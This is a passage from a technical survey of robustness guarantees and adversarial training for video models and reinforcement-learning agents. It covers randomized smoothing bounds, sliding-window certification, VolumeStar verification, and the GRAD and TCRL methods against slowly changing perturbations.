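This guarantee is hard to apply to video because the total perturbation across frames can be large. Suppose a tracker normally succeeds 95% of the time with σ = 0.4, and the attacker can add a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.01 to every frame. At 30 frames per second, the guaranteed success rate is 72% for a one-minute video, 4% for ten minutes and practically zero for an hour. Real attacks also use much larger perturbations. The guarantee falls below 50% once the total ℓ2 norm exceeds 0.66, but changing every pixel value in a single 224-by-224 frame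 by 8/255 gives a norm of 12.2.

### The sliding-window bound

The guarantee weakens as the stream gets longer because an early perturbation could affect every later prediction. If the model uses only a sliding window of w inputs, a perturbation to one input can affect at most w predictions. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues used this limit to prove a bound that doesn't depend on the length of the stream.

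They score each prediction from 0 to 1 and consider the average score over the stream. The attacker's budget is also an average: the mean ℓ2 norm of the perturbations is at most ε. As in Policy Smoothing, the model adds one draw of noise to each input. If $\tilde Z$ is the expected average score without an attack and $\tilde Z_\varepsilon$ is the lowest that an attacker can achieve, then

$$|\tilde Z-\tilde Z_\varepsilon|\ \le\ w\,\psi(\varepsilon),\qquad \psi(\varepsilon)=\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\Big)$$

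The function ψ gives the total variation between the noise distributions around two inputs a distance ε apart. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and approaches 1 as they move apart. For Gaussian noise, the error function erf, which is related to Φ, gives the exact value of ψ.

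The proof has three steps:

1. Change one input at a time. For w = 2, go from clean inputs $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1', x_2)$ and then to $(x_1', x_2')$. Each change affects the noise distribution of only one input. Because the score is between 0 and 1, its expected value can change by at most the total variation, $\psi(\|x_j'-x_j\|_2)$. The loss in one prediction is therefore at most the sum of these terms over its window.
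2. Add up the losses over all predictions. Each input belongs to at most w windows, so its term appears at most w times. The average loss is then at most w times the average of ψ over the stream.
3. Apply Jensen's inequality. The curve of ψ flattens as the distance grows, so the average of ψ is at most ψ of the average distance, which is at most ψ(ε).

The last step also explains why the bound still holds for the large bursts that an average budget allows. With σ = 0.4, ten perturbations of size 0.1 have ψ values that add up to 0.995, while a single perturbation of size 1.0 has a ψ of 0.789. A burst of any size can't take more than the full score from any one prediction.

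With ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.4, ψ(ε) is about 0.0995. For a window of length w = 2, the average score can fall by at most 0.20, so a model that scores 0.95 still scores at least 0.75. For w = 10, it can fall by 0.995, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. For small ε, the bound is roughly 0.4wε/σ, so a window twice as long needs twice as much noise for the same guarantee.

Kumar and colleagues point out that they haven't shown the bound to be tight. For Gaussian noise, one can in fact improve it by treating each window as a single input. The ℓ2 norm of a window's perturbation is at most the sum of the norms for its separate inputs, and applying Jensen's inequality to that sum gives ψ(wε) instead of wψ(ε):

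| Window | Largest loss by the published bound, wψ(ε) | Largest loss by ψ(wε) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.199 | 0.197 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.789 |
| 16 | 1.59 (no guarantee) | 0.954 |

The improvement is too small to help a typical video classifier with a window of 16 frames. To limit the loss to 0.2 with σ = 0.4, the average perturbation would have to stay below about 0.0125 per frame. Changing one colour value by three steps out of 255 uses up almost all of this. The usual limit of 8/255 per colour value allows perturbations almost a thousand times larger. Because the bound applies to an average, a loss of 0.2 would also allow about 12 minutes of continuous failure in an hour of video.

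The published proof treats the perturbed inputs as fixed, so it doesn't directly cover an attacker who reacts to earlier noise. The proof can extend to this attacker if the stream is recorded. Given everything that has happened so far, the next noisy input still has a Gaussian distribution around its perturbed value, so the argument of changing one input at a time still works. The extension fails if the model's outputs change later inputs, but Policy Smoothing covers that case.

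Kumar and colleagues also prove the same bound for an attacker who can perturb an input differently in every window that contains it, with ε as the average over all these versions. In their tests, this attacker did considerably more damage than one who could perturb each input only once.

Those tests used speech recordings and motion-sensor data instead of video, mostly with w = 2. One model recognised spoken digits in recordings split into quarter-second pieces, and the other recognised activities such as walking and sitting from body-worn sensors. Attacks on the smoothed models never pushed performance below the guaranteed level. As the theory predicts, the guarantees were weaker for longer windows.

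*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) points out that smoothing certifies robustness only in the space where the defender adds noise, so a guarantee for changes to a recording's features differs from one for changes to the recording itself. Likewise, a video system that adds noise to each frame's features would have a guarantee for changes to those features, which doesn't directly cover changes to pixels.

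The sliding-window bound soon becomes useless for a model with a long memory. SAM 2, for example, keeps the first frame permanently, so its window is the whole video.

### Guarantees for fixed clips

Existing guarantees specific to video cover clips of fixed length. In *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019) studied classifiers that combine a convolutional network with a recurrent one. They looked for the smallest change in a clip's optical flow that would change its label. Because they could not check every possible change, they checked points on a grid and used a limit on how fast the network's output can change to rule out errors between the points. On videos from UCF101, this gave upper and lower bounds on the size of the smallest label-changing change. These bounds are in terms of optical flow, so they do not convert directly into a limit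 on pixel changes.

Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe a newer method called VolumeStar, which works with pixels. It represents all allowed versions of a clip as one set:

$$\Theta=\Big\{c+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i v_i\ :\ |\alpha_i|\le\varepsilon\Big\}$$

Here c is the clean clip, each $v_i$ is one direction in which the attacker can change it, and $\alpha_i$ is the size of that change. The software passes the whole set through the network layer by layer and computes a set that contains every possible output. If the correct label has the highest score at every point in the final set, no allowed perturbation can change the predicted label. The method supports 3D convolutional classifiers such as C3D and I3D.

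VolumeStar adds no noise to the video, and its guarantee covers every allowed perturbation of the clip, including those an attacker chooses frame by frame. But the guarantee applies to a single clip, not a stream, and computing it exactly can become impractical for large networks. Tumlin and colleagues offer a faster version that samples the allowed perturbations and gives a probabilistic guarantee. This guarantee is presumably weaker against an attacker, who would look for the rare perturbations that random samples miss.

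### Training against perturbations that change slowly

Adversarial training can improve robustness without proving anything about it. It usually sets a separate limit on the perturbation at each step. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, added a limit on how much the perturbation can change from one step to the next:

$$\|\delta_t\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad \|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t\|\le\bar\varepsilon$$

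The limit $\bar\varepsilon$ on how much the perturbation can change per step is motivated by physical disturbances such as wind, which rarely reverses direction in an instant. It is usually set to ε/5, so a perturbation needs at least ten steps to go from +ε to −ε. If $\bar\varepsilon$ is 2ε or more, this limit has no effect.

Attacks sometimes did more damage under an extra limit, even though a limit can't make the best possible attack stronger. Against one robust agent, the attack worked best with $\bar\varepsilon$ = 0.02 and weakened as the limit loosened. Liang and colleagues explain that the limit narrows the search, which makes good perturbations easier to find. An agent trained against attackers without the limit may therefore never have encountered the strongest slow attacks.

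Their training method, GRAD, is a game between an agent and an attacker, each of which collects a set of strategies:

1. Measure how well every agent strategy performs against every attacker strategy.
2. Find the equilibrium, a mix of strategies for each side from which neither can gain by switching to another strategy in its set.
3. Train a new agent against attackers drawn from the attacker's mix, and a new attacker against agents drawn from the agent's mix.
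4. Add both to the sets and repeat until new strategies bring almost no gain.

Training against a mix of attackers prevents the agent from learning to resist only the latest one. Liang and colleagues proved that the process reaches an approximate equilibrium for tasks of limited length with a fixed number of possible actions. The proof doesn't cover their experiments, because the simulated robots they used have a continuous range of movements.

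On five robots, GRAD earned on average 45% more reward than the strongest other method when a slowly changing attack altered what the robot observed. A further test gave the attacker a longer memory by limiting each perturbation relative to the average of the last ten:

| Robot | Reward with GRAD | Reward with the better of two other methods | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,869 | 2,334 | 23% |
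| Walker2d | 3,134 | 2,619 | 20% |
| HalfCheetah | 4,439 | 4,228 | 5% |
| Ant | 3,617 | 3,229 | 12% |
| Humanoid | 2,736 | 2,017 | 36% |

The evaluation was careful because each agent faced new attackers trained specifically against it. But GRAD trained for 10 or 20 million steps, while one group of competing methods trained for 2 or 10 million, so some of GRAD's advantage may come from longer training.

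### TCRL and a limit that grows

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, trained agents that must earn rewards while keeping a safety cost low, for example by staying out of a dangerous area. Their limit on the change between steps grows with the size of earlier perturbations:

$$\|\delta_t-\delta_{t-1}\|\le\bar\varepsilon_t,\qquad \bar\varepsilon_t=\bar\varepsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\,\|\delta_{t-1}\|$$

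where α is between 0 and 1. The limit can only grow, so against a persistent attacker it eventually stops restricting anything. If it starts at ε/5, α is 0.1 and every perturbation has size ε, it reaches 2ε after 18 steps. In a video at 30 frames per second, that would take 0.6 seconds.

TCRL uses a network to estimate the highest future safety cost that an attacker could cause, without training an attacker. The estimate assumes that the attacker can provoke the worst action available within the perturbation budget at every step. Training keeps this estimate below a threshold. The published formula for the estimate includes every perturbation up to size ε, whatever the previous one was, so this part of the defence doesn't depend on the limit on how much the perturbation can change between steps. Two further constraints make the rewards less correlated over time and prevent sudden changes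 in their distribution, so that an attacker can't easily learn to predict them.

The next table shows the results under the slowly changing attack and, for comparison, TCRL's reward without an attack. A lower safety cost is better.

| Task | Safety cost, no robust training | Safety cost, trained against an older attack | Safety cost, TCRL | TCRL's reward, no attack | TCRL's reward, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
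| Ball-Circle | 75.44 | 25.32 | 3.84 | 669 | 709 |
| Ball-Run | 241.54 | 29.32 | 1.56 | 1,032 | 1,155 |
| Car-Circle | 2.72 | 2.80 | 2.38 | 161 | 177 |
| Car-Run | 30.78 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 760 | 900 |

TCRL had the lowest safety cost in every task, though the differences in Car-Circle are small compared with the variation between runs. But its rewards rose under attack, which is suspicious because the attacker was trying to lower them. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise to TCRL's cautious strategy, which gives up some reward when there is no attack.

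A weak attack seems a better explanation. The attacker tried to lower the reward and raise the safety cost, with more weight on the reward. In Car-Run, the reward rose by 140 points and the cost by only 0.18, so the attacker would have done better by not changing the observations. An older attack without the limit between steps also caused a higher safety cost for TCRL in all four tasks, including 15.56 in Ball-Circle. The results therefore show a clear improvement over ordinary training, but they don't show how well TCRL would perform against the strongest slow attack.

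### From control tasks to video

The limit on change between steps is easy to apply to pixels. With a budget of 8 colour levels per frame and a limit of 1.6 on the change from one frame to the next, a perturbation could no longer flicker between +8 and −8, but it could still stay constant throughout the video or drift slowly. Such perturbations would be useful training examples for a video model because smoothing over time and shuffling frames work poorly against them.

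A strict limit on how much a perturbation changes between frames would exclude one that follows a moving object, because it changes at each fixed pixel. For moving scenes, the limit would need to compare each perturbation with the previous one shifted along the optical flow, which would allow such attacks and still exclude flicker.

The training game is harder to transfer to video. The robots in these experiments observe at most a few hundred numbers per step, far fewer than the colour values in a video frame, yet GRAD took 20 to 40 hours on one V100 graphics card. Liang and colleagues left tasks with image inputs to future work. Training on perturbed videos helped SAM 2 only a little against the first-frame attack by Gebremedhin and colleagues. That attack perturbs a single frame, so a limit on how much the perturbation can change between frames would exclude it unless the perturbation built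 up and faded gradually. A model trained only against slowly changing perturbations might therefore remain vulnerable to it.
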